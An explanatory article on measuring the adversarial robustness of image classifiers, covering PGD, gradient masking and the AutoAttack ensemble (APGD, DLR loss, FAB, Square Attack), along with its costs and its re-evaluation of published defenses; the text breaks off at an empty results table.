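# Re-evaluating adversarially trained models with AutoAttack and other attack ensembles

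## What does it mean to measure a classifier's robustness with attacks?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make the classifier return a wrong label. The alteration can be too slight for a person to notice. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) recounts a well-known case in which a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda makes a network label it a gibbon with high confidence.

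Researchers have proposed many defenses, which are methods for making classifiers resist such changes, and they usually test a defense by attacking it. In 2020, Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, an automatic ensemble of four attacks, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, and ran it on about fifty published models. Many lost most of their reported robustness. Most models trained against one particular multi-step attack lost a few percentage points of accuracy under attack.

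### The threat set and robust accuracy

Every evaluation first defines a threat set, which is the set of all altered inputs the attacker may use. Without this limit, an attacker could replace the panda with a real gibbon. The most studied threat set contains every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a fixed amount ε. The largest of these differences is the ℓ∞ distance between the two images.

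Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of color photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. The customary limit on the change to each number is ε = 8/255 of the full range, or about 3%. Some papers round this to 0.031. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and the attacker chooses the change separately for each of the image's 3,072 numbers.

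Researchers pick ε small enough that the correct label should stay the same throughout the threat set. Larger limits soon stop making sense. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, Carlini (2019) criticized DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defenses, for using limits of half the pixel range or more, which let an attacker turn any image solid grey. Even a sensible ε describes real attackers poorly, since they need not stay within it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but argue that a classifier that fails within such a small set will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

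Ordinary accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly for every member of the threat set, so an image counts as an error if even one member is mislabeled. The threat set is too large to check one member at a time. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take 17 whole values, the set around that image has roughly 10^3,780 members. Exact methods that avoid checking every member do not scale either. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

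Random sampling is unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. Evaluators therefore search deliberately for inputs that cause failures, and a procedure that does this is called an attack.

### How a gradient attack searches

A network's last layer produces one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, written z₁ to z_K for K classes, and the network's label is the class with the highest one. To turn logits into probabilities, the network exponentiates each of them and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class y:

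L = −log p_y = −z_y + log(e^z₁ + … + e^z_K)

The loss is close to zero when the network is confident and right, and it grows as probability moves to the other classes. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to increase it. Both use the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest.

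The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, moving every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(θ, x_t, y)) )

Here x_t is the altered image after t steps, θ is the network's weights, α is the step size, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The projection Π moves any point outside the threat set to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ threat set, this means clipping each value to its allowed range. For example, suppose a red value starts at 120, the step size is 2, the limit is 8, and the gradient is positive at every step. The value rises to 122, 124, 126 and 128. A fifth step would take it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. The attack often begins at a random point in the threat set, and an evaluator can run it again from other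 points. These repeat runs are called restarts.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built a training method on this attack. They stated the goal as a min-max problem:

minimize over θ: E( max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

S is the set of permitted changes δ, and E is the average over images and their labels. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. PGD adversarial training runs PGD on each batch of images against the current network, then updates the weights using the altered images instead of the originals. For CIFAR-10, the group used seven PGD steps of size 2, with a limit of 8.

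PGD only approximates the inner maximum, which is the highest loss any permitted change to the image can cause. If it found the true maximum, a small enough value would guarantee robustness to every permitted change. But the loss has many local peaks, and gradient steps climb toward a nearby one, which may not be the highest. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images. The peaks it found were far apart, but their loss values were tightly clustered, with no outliers. The group conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, and that a network robust to PGD would therefore be robust to all such attacks.

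That is suggestive, but the experiment could only sample peaks that PGD can reach, and the group acknowledged that isolated, much higher peaks might exist. The outer step also lacks a full theoretical justification. Danskin's theorem justifies updating the weights at the attacked image if the inner maximum is exact and the loss is smooth, but neither condition holds for these networks. The case for the method rests on the observation that the loss on attacked images falls steadily during training.

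### Why the result is an upper bound

If an attack finds a member of the threat set that the model misclassifies, the model is not robust on that image. A failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust, because a better attack might succeed. The accuracy that remains after an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Certification methods prove lower bounds, but these are often far below the true robust accuracy.

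The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained shows how much measured robustness depends on the attack. It labeled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. The same network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. If the group had stopped at FGSM, it would have overstated the robust accuracy by at least ten points.

Evaluators usually run several attacks and have to combine the results. Averaging them is wrong because a real attacker would use whichever attack works rather than pick one at random. Adding weak attacks to an average also makes the defense look stronger. DEEPSEC averaged its results, even across different threat sets. Carlini notes that DEEPSEC's averages ranked a defense called NAT first on CIFAR-10, although earlier attacks had shown NAT to be less robust than PGD adversarial training.

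Reporting only the most damaging attack is better, but it can still greatly overestimate robustness. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, gives an example with two test images and two attacks. One attack fools the model only on the first image, and the other only on the second. Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who tries both on each image fools the model every time, so the robust accuracy is zero. With n images and n attacks, each of which succeeds on a different image, the model still classifies all but one image correctly under any one attack, and its robust accuracy is still zero.

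An evaluation with several attacks should take the worst result for each image, then average over images. An image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. Goodfellow called this attack bundling, and AutoAttack is scored this way. Running PGD with n restarts likewise amounts to bundling n attacks.

### Gradient masking

Some attacks fail even with more steps and restarts. Sometimes a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though altered inputs that fool the model still exist. Papernot, McDaniel, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) named this defect gradient masking in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*.

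An attack that follows the slope of the loss can fail even when the threat set contains misclassified inputs. This is easiest to see when the input is a single number. On a graph of loss against input, the original input is at zero and the threat set runs from −ε to ε. For an ordinary network, the curve slopes at zero, and following it in the direction of increasing loss leads to a region where the label is wrong. Suppose the curve is instead flat around zero and then jumps, still inside the threat set, to the same high loss as before. The misclassified region is unchanged, but an attacker starting at zero measures no slope and cannot tell which way to go.

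Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) drew a picture of this kind in *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* and described a way around the problem. The attacker trains a substitute network to imitate the defended one, uses the substitute's gradients to create adversarial images, and tries those images on the defended network. They often fool it, because different networks tend to make the same mistakes. An attack like this, which uses only the defended model's outputs, is called a black-box attack, while a white-box attack uses the model's own gradients.

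Masking can also occur where the loss curve is steep. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes masked networks whose loss rises sharply right beside the data point and then drops again, so the gradient leads only up a small bump. In all these cases, the gradient at the input does not point usefully toward the nearest adversarial examples, which is how *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines masking.

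Goodfellow and Papernot use a thought experiment to show why masking gradients doesn't protect a network. In it, an ordinary network is modified to return only the most likely class, without the probabilities. A tiny change to the image now leaves the output unchanged, so an attacker has no gradient to follow, but every image that fooled the original network still fools the modified one.

### Nine defenses and one exception

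*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how common gradient masking was. It examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand white-box attacks but had no mathematical proof. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking caused by a defense's design.

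The study chose each attack according to why the defense's gradients were unusable. Some defenses put a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding the pixel values, in front of the network. Against these, the researchers ran the defense as built but replaced that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, a technique they called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Other defenses changed the image or the network at random on every run, and averaging the gradient over many runs recovered a useful direction. A third group passed the image through a long chain of computations in which gradients vanish or explode, and BPDA or a change of variables worked against those.

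The attacks completely defeated six of the seven defenses and partly defeated the other, by the study's count. PixelDefend cleans each image with a generative model before classifying it, and its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from a claimed 46% to 9%. Defense-GAN, which works on a similar idea, kept 55% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 when combined with adversarial training. The new attack cut that to 30%, less than adversarial training achieves alone.

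One of the study's results later needed correction. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) reported that the study had re-implemented stochastic activation pruning, a defense that switches off neurons at random, without averaging its output over repeated runs. The original attack failed against the correct version, but a revised attack using BPDA cut the defense's accuracy to 0.1%, so the conclusion that the defense was broken still held.

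Two of the defenses did not obfuscate their gradients. One was PGD adversarial training, and the other was a variant of adversarial training with a claimed accuracy of only 16% at about half the usual ε, where PGD adversarial training keeps over 70%. Athalye and colleagues describe their ℓ∞ attacks only in general terms, as PGD run until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 iterations. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, they report 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031 without breaking it down by attack. This is no lower than the 45.8% its developers had measured.

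They also give a reason to believe the figure. Masked gradients tend to produce recognizable symptoms: one-step attacks beat multi-step ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss, and a larger ε does not help the attacker, who may not reach complete success even with no limit on ε. Mądry's group had checked for all of these. On CIFAR-10, seven PGD steps using the network's own gradients left 50.0% accuracy, while images made the same way against a separately trained copy left 64.2%. The white-box attack was stronger, as one would expect if the gradients were not masked. The group also invited outsiders to attack a CIFAR-10 model, releasing its weights in December 2017 and opening a leaderboard for white-box attacks on the *cifar10 challenge* page.

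In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that most proposed defenses were soon shown to have been evaluated incorrectly or incompletely. In 2020, Croce and Hein still listed adversarial training among the few approaches that nobody had defeated.

But nobody yet knew whether a stronger and more varied attack would break adversarial training as well. Most of the evidence came from PGD with a fixed step size on the cross-entropy loss. The training images were made the same way, and a network trained against one kind of search might resist only that kind. Mądry's group had also tried the margin loss, which is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit. Accuracy was 46.8%, close to the earlier result, but the search was still PGD. Croce and Hein had identified both the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as reasons why PGD can overestimate robustness.

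## How does AutoAttack work?

Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of PGD that Croce and Hein designed to fix faults they had found in the original. The other two, FAB and Square Attack, already existed. They search for adversarial examples differently and can succeed where PGD gets stuck.

### What goes wrong with ordinary PGD

PGD's results depend heavily on the step size, which the user must choose. Large steps can carry the image back and forth across a peak in the loss without landing near the top. With very small steps, the attack may run out of iterations before it gets close to a peak. The best step size also differs from model to model. Before comparing PGD with other attacks in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) had to try six step sizes on several models to find one that worked well on average.

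Ordinary PGD keeps the same step size for the whole run, even after the loss stops rising. It also takes the same steps whether it has 20 iterations or 1,000. Croce and Hein found that the loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so the number of iterations is a poor measure of an attack's strength.

PGD usually maximizes the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can shrink to zero when a network's logits are large. A better step size does not fix this, so Croce and Hein changed both how PGD takes steps and the loss it maximizes.

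### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD, or APGD, sets its own step size. Each iteration has two parts:

z_(k+1) = Π( x_k + η · sign(∇L(x_k)) )

x_(k+1) = Π( x_k + 0.75 · (z_(k+1) − x_k) + 0.25 · (x_k − x_(k−1)) )

Here x_k is the altered image after k steps, η is the current step size, and Π is the projection back into the threat set. The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second line takes three quarters of that step and adds a quarter of the previous move. This momentum term keeps the image from swinging back and forth too much while the steps are large.

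APGD's initial step size is 2ε, the full width of the allowed range. For the red value of 120 from the earlier example, which the attacker may move anywhere between 112 and 128, that is 16. If the gradient is positive, the first step takes the value to 136, and the projection returns it to 128. Suppose the gradient then turns negative. An ordinary PGD step of the same size would take the value down to 112. APGD adds three quarters of that step (−12) to a quarter of the previous move of 8 (2), so the value drops by 10 to 118.

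Large steps let the attack explore the whole threat set. To home in on a peak, it needs smaller ones, and APGD decides at a series of checkpoints whether to halve the step size. It does so if either of these conditions holds:

- The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

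The 75% rule detects an attack that keeps overshooting. The other rule detects cycles, in which the loss repeatedly climbs for several steps and drops back without exceeding its previous maximum. Whenever APGD halves the step size, it also returns to the image with the highest loss so far. A smaller step searches a smaller area, so it makes sense to search around the best image found.

The checkpoints depend on the total number of iterations, N. Let d_j be the length of the interval that ends at checkpoint j, as a share of N. The first interval is d_1 = 0.22, and each later one follows from the one before:

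d_(j+1) = max( d_j − 0.03, 0.06 )

Checkpoint j falls at iteration (d_1 + … + d_j) · N, rounded up, where N is the iteration budget and d_i is the length of interval i as a fraction of N. Each interval is shorter than the last by 3% of the budget, until the length reaches a minimum of 6%. With 100 iterations, the intervals are 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6 steps long, so the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At iteration 22, APGD keeps its step size only if the loss rose in at least 17 of the 22 steps. If it halves the step size at each of the first four checkpoints, the step size falls from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and then 1 by iteration 70. With 1,000 iterations, the first checkpoint is at iteration 220, so a larger budget allows longer exploration.

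Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD on four adversarially trained models, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10. They ran PGD for 1,000 iterations at each of seven step sizes, with the same momentum as APGD. PGD levelled off at a lower loss than APGD at every step size. With more iterations, APGD's loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher than with fewer.

In a broader test on 43 models, APGD with the cross-entropy loss lowered accuracy more than the best of six PGD variants on 32 of them. Most of the models on which APGD did worse had masked gradients, and on those models PGD did best with a fixed step of 2ε. Croce and Hein suggest that PGD with such large steps works as a kind of informed random search, which helps when the gradient is unreliable.

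### Why the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 doesn't change which logit is highest, so the network gives every image the same label as before and has the same adversarial examples. But the change can make PGD on the cross-entropy loss go from succeeding to failing completely.

To see why, start from the gradient of the loss with respect to the image:

∇L = −(1 − p_y) · ∇z_y + Σ p_i · ∇z_i

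The sum runs over the wrong classes, and p_i is the probability the network gives to class i. Probabilities add up to one, so 1 − p_y equals the sum of the wrong-class probabilities. Substituting this gives

∇L = Σ p_i · ∇(z_i − z_y)

Each term in the cross-entropy gradient is a direction that raises one wrong class's logit relative to the correct class's logit, weighted by the wrong class's probability. When the network is very confident in the correct class, all of these weights are close to zero.

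Multiplying the logits by a factor c makes the network more confident. The probability of wrong class i becomes at most e^(−c(z_y − z_i)), which shrinks exponentially as c grows. The logit differences and their gradients grow only in proportion to c, so their product with this probability still approaches zero.

In exact arithmetic this would not matter for an ℓ∞ attack, which uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient. But computers store numbers with limited precision. Most networks run in single precision, which uses 32 bits per number and can hold positive numbers only down to about 1.4 × 10^−45. Anything much smaller underflows: the computer replaces it with zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack stays where it is.

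Suppose a network has four classes with logits 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. The probabilities are about 0.862, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.006, which give the gradient usable weights. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives 500, 300, 100 and 0. The largest wrong-class probability is then about e^−200, or 10^−87, so all the weights underflow and the computed gradient is exactly zero. A factor of a little over 50 would have the same effect.

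Rounding causes errors even sooner. With a factor of 10, the probability of the correct class is about 1 − 2 × 10^−9, which rounds to 1 in single precision. The computed weight on ∇z_y is then zero, while the weight on the runner-up's gradient is still nonzero. As a result, the attack follows a direction that raises the runner-up's logit but ignores the effect on the correct class's logit. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies underflow and rounding as the key sources of error in these gradients, and relates the size of the error to the gap between the two highest logits.

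In their paper on FAB, Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network trained with a new loss function. PGD on the cross-entropy loss left the network with 90.2% accuracy. After they divided the logits by a million, the same attack left it with 12.9%, and a larger step size reduced that to 2.5%.

A network can also block gradient attacks by accident. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained networks with no defense to tell whether a voter has marked a bubble on a ballot. Standard gradient attacks on three of them failed on some images, even with no limit on the size of the change, because the computed gradients were zero.

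### The DLR loss

One way to avoid the exponentials is to maximize the margin loss, which in the example is 3 − 5 = −2. Multiplying the logits by 100 changes the loss to −200, so the gradient grows instead of vanishing. But the gradient's size still depends on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that a defense could in principle exploit this by rescaling them to an extreme.

They proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, loss, which divides the margin loss by another difference between logits:

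DLR = −( z_y − max z_i ) / ( z_π1 − z_π3 )

The maximum is over the wrong classes, and z_π1 and z_π3 are the highest and third-highest logits. If the correct class has logit 5 and the others have 3, 1 and 0, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −(500 − 300)/(500 − 100), which is also −0.5. Adding the same number to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged, because the formula contains only differences. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the network classifies the input correctly, and is positive only when it misclassifies it.

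The denominator also affects which logits the attack changes. In the example, lowering the third logit from 1 to 0 raises the loss from −0.5 to −0.4, while raising it to 2 lowers the loss to about −0.67. Maximizing the loss therefore tends to raise the runner-up's logit toward that of the correct class without raising the third logit with it, which is a good way to change the label.

The DLR formula needs at least three classes. Mahmood's group had only two, marked and blank, so they had to modify the loss to use it on their ballot networks. Yu and colleagues object that DLR ignores most of the logits and so may lose useful information. They propose going back to cross-entropy and rescaling the logits at every step.

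AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which tries to move the image into one chosen wrong class t:

Targeted DLR = −( z_y − z_t ) / ( z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2 )

The new denominator avoids a case where the old one would make the gradient zero. Suppose the target is the class with logit 1, the third-highest. With the old denominator, the loss would be −(5 − 1)/(5 − 1) = −1. It would stay at −1 as long as the order of the logits stayed the same, so its gradient would be zero. The new denominator uses the average of the third and fourth logits, which gives a loss of −4/4.5, or about −0.89, and this value changes as the target's logit rises.

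The choice of loss mattered more than the choice of step size. With cross-entropy loss, the best-performing version of PGD reduced the average accuracy of the 43 models to 54.84%, and APGD reduced it to 54.00%. APGD reduced it further with the margin loss, to 49.46%, and with the untargeted DLR loss, to 48.53%. These last two averages are close, but on individual models the margin loss left up to 21 points more accuracy than DLR and never more than 5 points less.

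On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet (a much larger one with 1,000), targeted APGD with nine target classes beat untargeted APGD with five restarts in 35 of 36 comparisons. On MNIST, the untargeted version usually did better, but Square Attack was stronger than either.

Croce and Hein still kept one run of APGD on the cross-entropy loss because it gave the best results against randomized classifiers. The label such a classifier gives an image can change from one run to the next, so it helps to push the probability of the correct class as low as possible rather than stop as soon as the label flips.

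### FAB

APGD searches for the highest loss within a fixed distance ε of the original image. FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) searches for the nearest misclassified image, and the evaluator then checks whether it lies within ε. A single run of FAB can therefore show how accuracy falls as ε grows, while PGD must be rerun for each ε.

The targeted version works with the difference g = z_t − z_y, which is negative while the correct class is ahead of the target. The decision boundary between the two classes is the set of images where g is zero. In a linear classifier the boundary is flat, and a formula gives the nearest point on it. A neural network's boundary is curved, so FAB replaces it with a flat approximation based on the gradient at the current image x_i:

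g(x) ≈ g(x_i) + ∇g(x_i) · (x − x_i) = 0

The ℓ∞ distance from the current image to this flat surface is the absolute value of g(x_i) divided by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Rescaling the logits multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the distance doesn't change. FAB also never computes probabilities, so it avoids the exponentials that make the cross-entropy gradient vanish.

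A hypothetical image with only two pixel values can illustrate one iteration. Each point is written as its change from the original, so the original is (0, 0). If the attack has reached (4, −4), where g is −0.4 and its gradient is (0.3, 0.1), the distance to the approximate boundary is 0.4/(0.3 + 0.1) = 1, and the nearest point on it is (5, −3). FAB also finds (3, 3), the point on the same boundary nearest to the original image.

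The point (3, 3) is more attractive because the change from the original is smaller. But FAB calculated the flat surface at (4, −4), and the approximation may be poor as far away as (3, 3). It therefore takes a weighted average of the two moves. The weight on the original's move is the current image's distance to the surface divided by the sum of both distances, here 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, but FAB caps it at 0.1. It also lengthens both moves by 5% to make crossing the real boundary more likely. The result is

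0.9 · (5.05, −2.95) + 0.1 · (3.15, 3.15) = (4.86, −2.34)

If the network mislabels this image, FAB records an adversarial example at distance 4.86. It then moves a tenth of the way back toward the original, to about (4.37, −2.11), and looks for a closer one. If the label is still correct, FAB continues from (4.86, −2.34). After the last iteration, FAB takes its best example and uses three more evaluations to search the line between it and the original for the point where the label changes. FAB also keeps pixel values within their valid limits throughout, a constraint this example leaves out.

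Croce and Hein built on an older attack called DeepFool, which also steps toward a flat approximation of the boundary. DeepFool has no step that pulls it back toward the original image, and it stops at the first misclassified point, so it often changes the image more than necessary. At each iteration, FAB's original version found the nearest boundary among all the wrong classes. This requires a separate gradient for each class, which takes a lot of computation with the thousand classes of ImageNet. The targeted version needs only the gradient of g, and it still succeeds if the image ends up in a wrong class other than the target.

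### Square Attack

Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is a black-box attack because it needs only the network's scores for each class, not its gradients. It builds on random search, a method from the 1960s that makes a random change and keeps it only if the result improves.

Square Attack begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, it shifts the red, green and blue values by ε, each randomly up or down. Its designers had noticed that convolutional networks are especially sensitive to such patterns.

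Each iteration then changes one square:

1. The attack looks up the current side length of the square in a fixed schedule and picks a random position for it.
2. For each of the three colors, it picks +2ε or −2ε at random and adds that amount to every value of that color in the square.
3. It projects the image back into the threat set.
4. It runs the network once and calculates the margin loss. If the loss is higher than the best so far, it keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the previous image.

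Suppose the original red value is 120 and the stripes have lowered it to 112. If the attack draws +16 for red, the value rises to 128. If it draws −16, the value falls to 96 and the projection returns it to 112. The red value therefore always sits at one end of its range. The group chose this design because successful ℓ∞ attacks usually push nearly every value to its limit.

The squares shrink over time, much as APGD's steps do. In AutoAttack, the first squares cover 80% of the image, making them 29 pixels wide on CIFAR-10. This share halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 iterations, so the last squares are about 4 pixels wide.

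Squares suit convolutional networks because the first layer processes the image in small square windows. For a given number of changed pixels, a square completely fills more of these windows than any other shape. Andriushchenko's group tested this on an ordinary ImageNet network. Square Attack needed an average of 73 queries (runs of the network) to fool it. When the attack instead changed the same number of pixels in scattered places, with a random direction for each value, it needed 401.

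A flat or misleading gradient cannot stop this kind of search. Andriushchenko and colleagues showed this on an MNIST model that Mądry's group had trained against ℓ∞ attacks. They instead limited perturbations by ℓ2 (straight-line) distance, a setting in which earlier work had found that the model masks its gradients. At a limit of 2.5, PGD with 100 restarts reduced accuracy to 36.0%, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%.

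### Combining the attacks

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order: APGD on the cross-entropy loss, targeted APGD on the DLR loss, targeted FAB, and Square Attack. Once an attack fools the classifier on an image, AutoAttack skips the later attacks for that image. This saves time and doesn't change the measured robust accuracy, because one successful attack is enough to count the image as non-robust.

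How much an extra attack helps depends on which images it makes the model misclassify, as well as how many. The table shows a made-up test with five images and three attacks.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | A and B together | A and C together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fooled | fooled | fooled | fooled | fooled |
| 2 | fooled | correct | fooled | fooled | fooled |
| 3 | correct | fooled | correct | fooled | correct |
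| 4 | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 5 | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Accuracy left | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 60% |

All three attacks have the same score. Adding B to A lowers the accuracy to 40%, because B fools the network on image 3. Adding C has no effect, because C succeeds on exactly the same images as A. Combining different attacks also lowers accuracy on real models. On one CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested, targeted APGD alone left 33.61% accuracy and targeted FAB alone left 31.19%, but the full ensemble left 29.35%. They therefore looked for attacks that differ from one another instead of simply adding more versions of PGD.

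Both targeted attacks run nine times per image, once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. This covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but leaves out 990 on ImageNet. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) gives examples of ImageNet images on which AutoAttack fails but APGD succeeds when aimed at the class ranked 18th or 52nd.

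Croce and Hein call their ensemble parameter-free. The attacks contain many constants, such as the 0.75 and 0.22 in APGD, but these stay the same for every model and dataset, so the user has nothing to tune. The set of attacks changed once. According to *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020), the documentation for their code, the targeted versions of APGD and FAB replaced the untargeted ones in August 2020. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still describes the same four kinds of attack and the same rules for APGD's step size.

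The code also includes two other versions. AutoAttack+, which takes more compute, adds untargeted APGD and FAB with five restarts each. A version for randomized classifiers runs only untargeted APGD, once with each loss, and averages 20 gradients at every step. It leaves out FAB, whose adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random change in the classifier can make them fail.

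### What a run costs

Running an attack mostly means running the network. A forward pass computes the logits for an image, and a backward pass computes a gradient. Each takes roughly the same time. Melamed and colleagues counted the passes that AutoAttack makes for an image that survives all four attacks:

| Attack | Setting | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 iterations | 100 | 100 |
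| Targeted APGD, DLR | 9 runs of 100 iterations | 900 | 900 |
| Targeted FAB | 9 runs of 100 iterations | 1,827 | 900 |
| Square Attack | 1 run of 5,000 queries | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | | 7,827 | 1,900 |

FAB needs two forward passes per iteration, one to build the linear approximation and one to check the new image, plus three per run for the final search. This brings AutoAttack's total to 9,727 passes per image. A single run of PGD with 20 steps takes about 40, so AutoAttack can require over 200 times as many.

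The average number of passes is lower because many images drop out early. *Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) counted the passes on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On one adversarially trained model, the full sequence took an average of 6,683 passes per image. APGD on the cross-entropy loss fooled the model on 28.6% of the images after 196 passes, and targeted APGD raised this to 32.2% after 1,440. FAB and Square Attack accounted for over three quarters of the passes but fooled the model on no further images.

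The group got similar results on two other adversarially trained models and concluded that the last two attacks, FAB and Square Attack, are not worth running on such models. But before skipping them, an evaluator has to know that the model's gradients are reliable. On a fourth model, whose defense relies on obfuscated gradients, the two APGD attacks succeeded on 75.6% of the images, FAB added nothing, and Square Attack raised the figure to 86.5%.

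## What did AutoAttack find when it was run on published defenses?

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of which appeared at leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences in 2019 and 2020. Forty-nine of the models are deterministic, meaning they always give the same image the same label. The rest include a random component and needed a modified version of the attack.

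The deterministic models comprise 36 for CIFAR-10, nine for MNIST, two for CIFAR-100 and two for ImageNet. Their developers trained 43 to resist ℓ∞-bounded changes and six to resist ℓ2-bounded changes. The trained weights were publicly available for 42 models. Croce and Hein got four more from the researchers who built them and trained the last three themselves, using the original code. Several other groups they contacted did not reply or could not supply a model or code, so the collection leaves out some defenses from the period.

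Croce and Hein attacked each model at the ε its own paper had used. They measured accuracy on the full test set (10,000 images for CIFAR-10), except on ImageNet, where they used 1,000 images to save computation. They used the same attack settings for all 49 models. Athalye's group had studied each defense and picked an attack to suit it, whereas Croce and Hein wanted to know how much an evaluator could find out without doing that.

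### Small losses and large ones

Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than reported for 48 of the 49 models. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight.

The losses fall into two clusters. In Croce and Hein's results, 35 models lost less than 7 points, 11 lost at least 23, and only three fell in between. Among the 36 models that lost less than 10 points, the median loss was about 2.9. Most of the original figures were therefore roughly right, and about a quarter were badly wrong. Evaluations that were all slightly too weak in the same way would be expected to produce a single cluster of small losses.

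Only the model from Qin and colleagues did not lose accuracy. They had reported 52.81%, and AutoAttack left it with 52.84%, a difference of three images in 10,000. Their own evaluation used a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, or up to 36,000 gradient steps per image. AutoAttack computes at most 1,900 gradients per image, so it nearly matched an attack that used far more computation.

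No single attack in the ensemble would have given the same results. Targeted APGD alone reduced accuracy below the reported figure on 45 models, targeted FAB on 39, APGD with the cross-entropy loss on 21, and Square Attack on 17, including all nine MNIST models. Some attacks failed badly on particular models. On one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 89.48% under APGD with the cross-entropy loss and 0% under targeted APGD. Targeted APGD was the most dependable of the four. Accuracy under it was never more than 12 points higher than under the best attack on the same model, while the largest gap was 59 points for FAB and 70 for Square Attack.

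### Results on CIFAR-10

The table below compares twelve of the CIFAR-10 models. Half of them come from training methods that use a multi-step attack. Mądry's network is the basic version, and the others modify the recipe:

- TRADES trains the network to be accurate on the original images and to give similar outputs on the attacked ones.
- Carmon and colleagues added unlabeled images to the training data.
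- Hendrycks and colleagues started from a network that they had already trained on other data.
- Rice and colleagues stopped training early, before the network overfitted.
- Qin and colleagues trained the loss to change almost linearly around each image.

The remaining defenses work in other ways. Feature scattering and adversarial interpolation create altered training images by comparing the network's internal features for different images, instead of raising the loss on the correct label. Bilateral adversarial training alters both the images and the labels. The k-winners-take-all defense keeps the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Mustafa and colleagues separate the internal features of different classes, and Pang and colleagues replace the cross-entropy loss.

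| Model | Accuracy on original images | Reported robust accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
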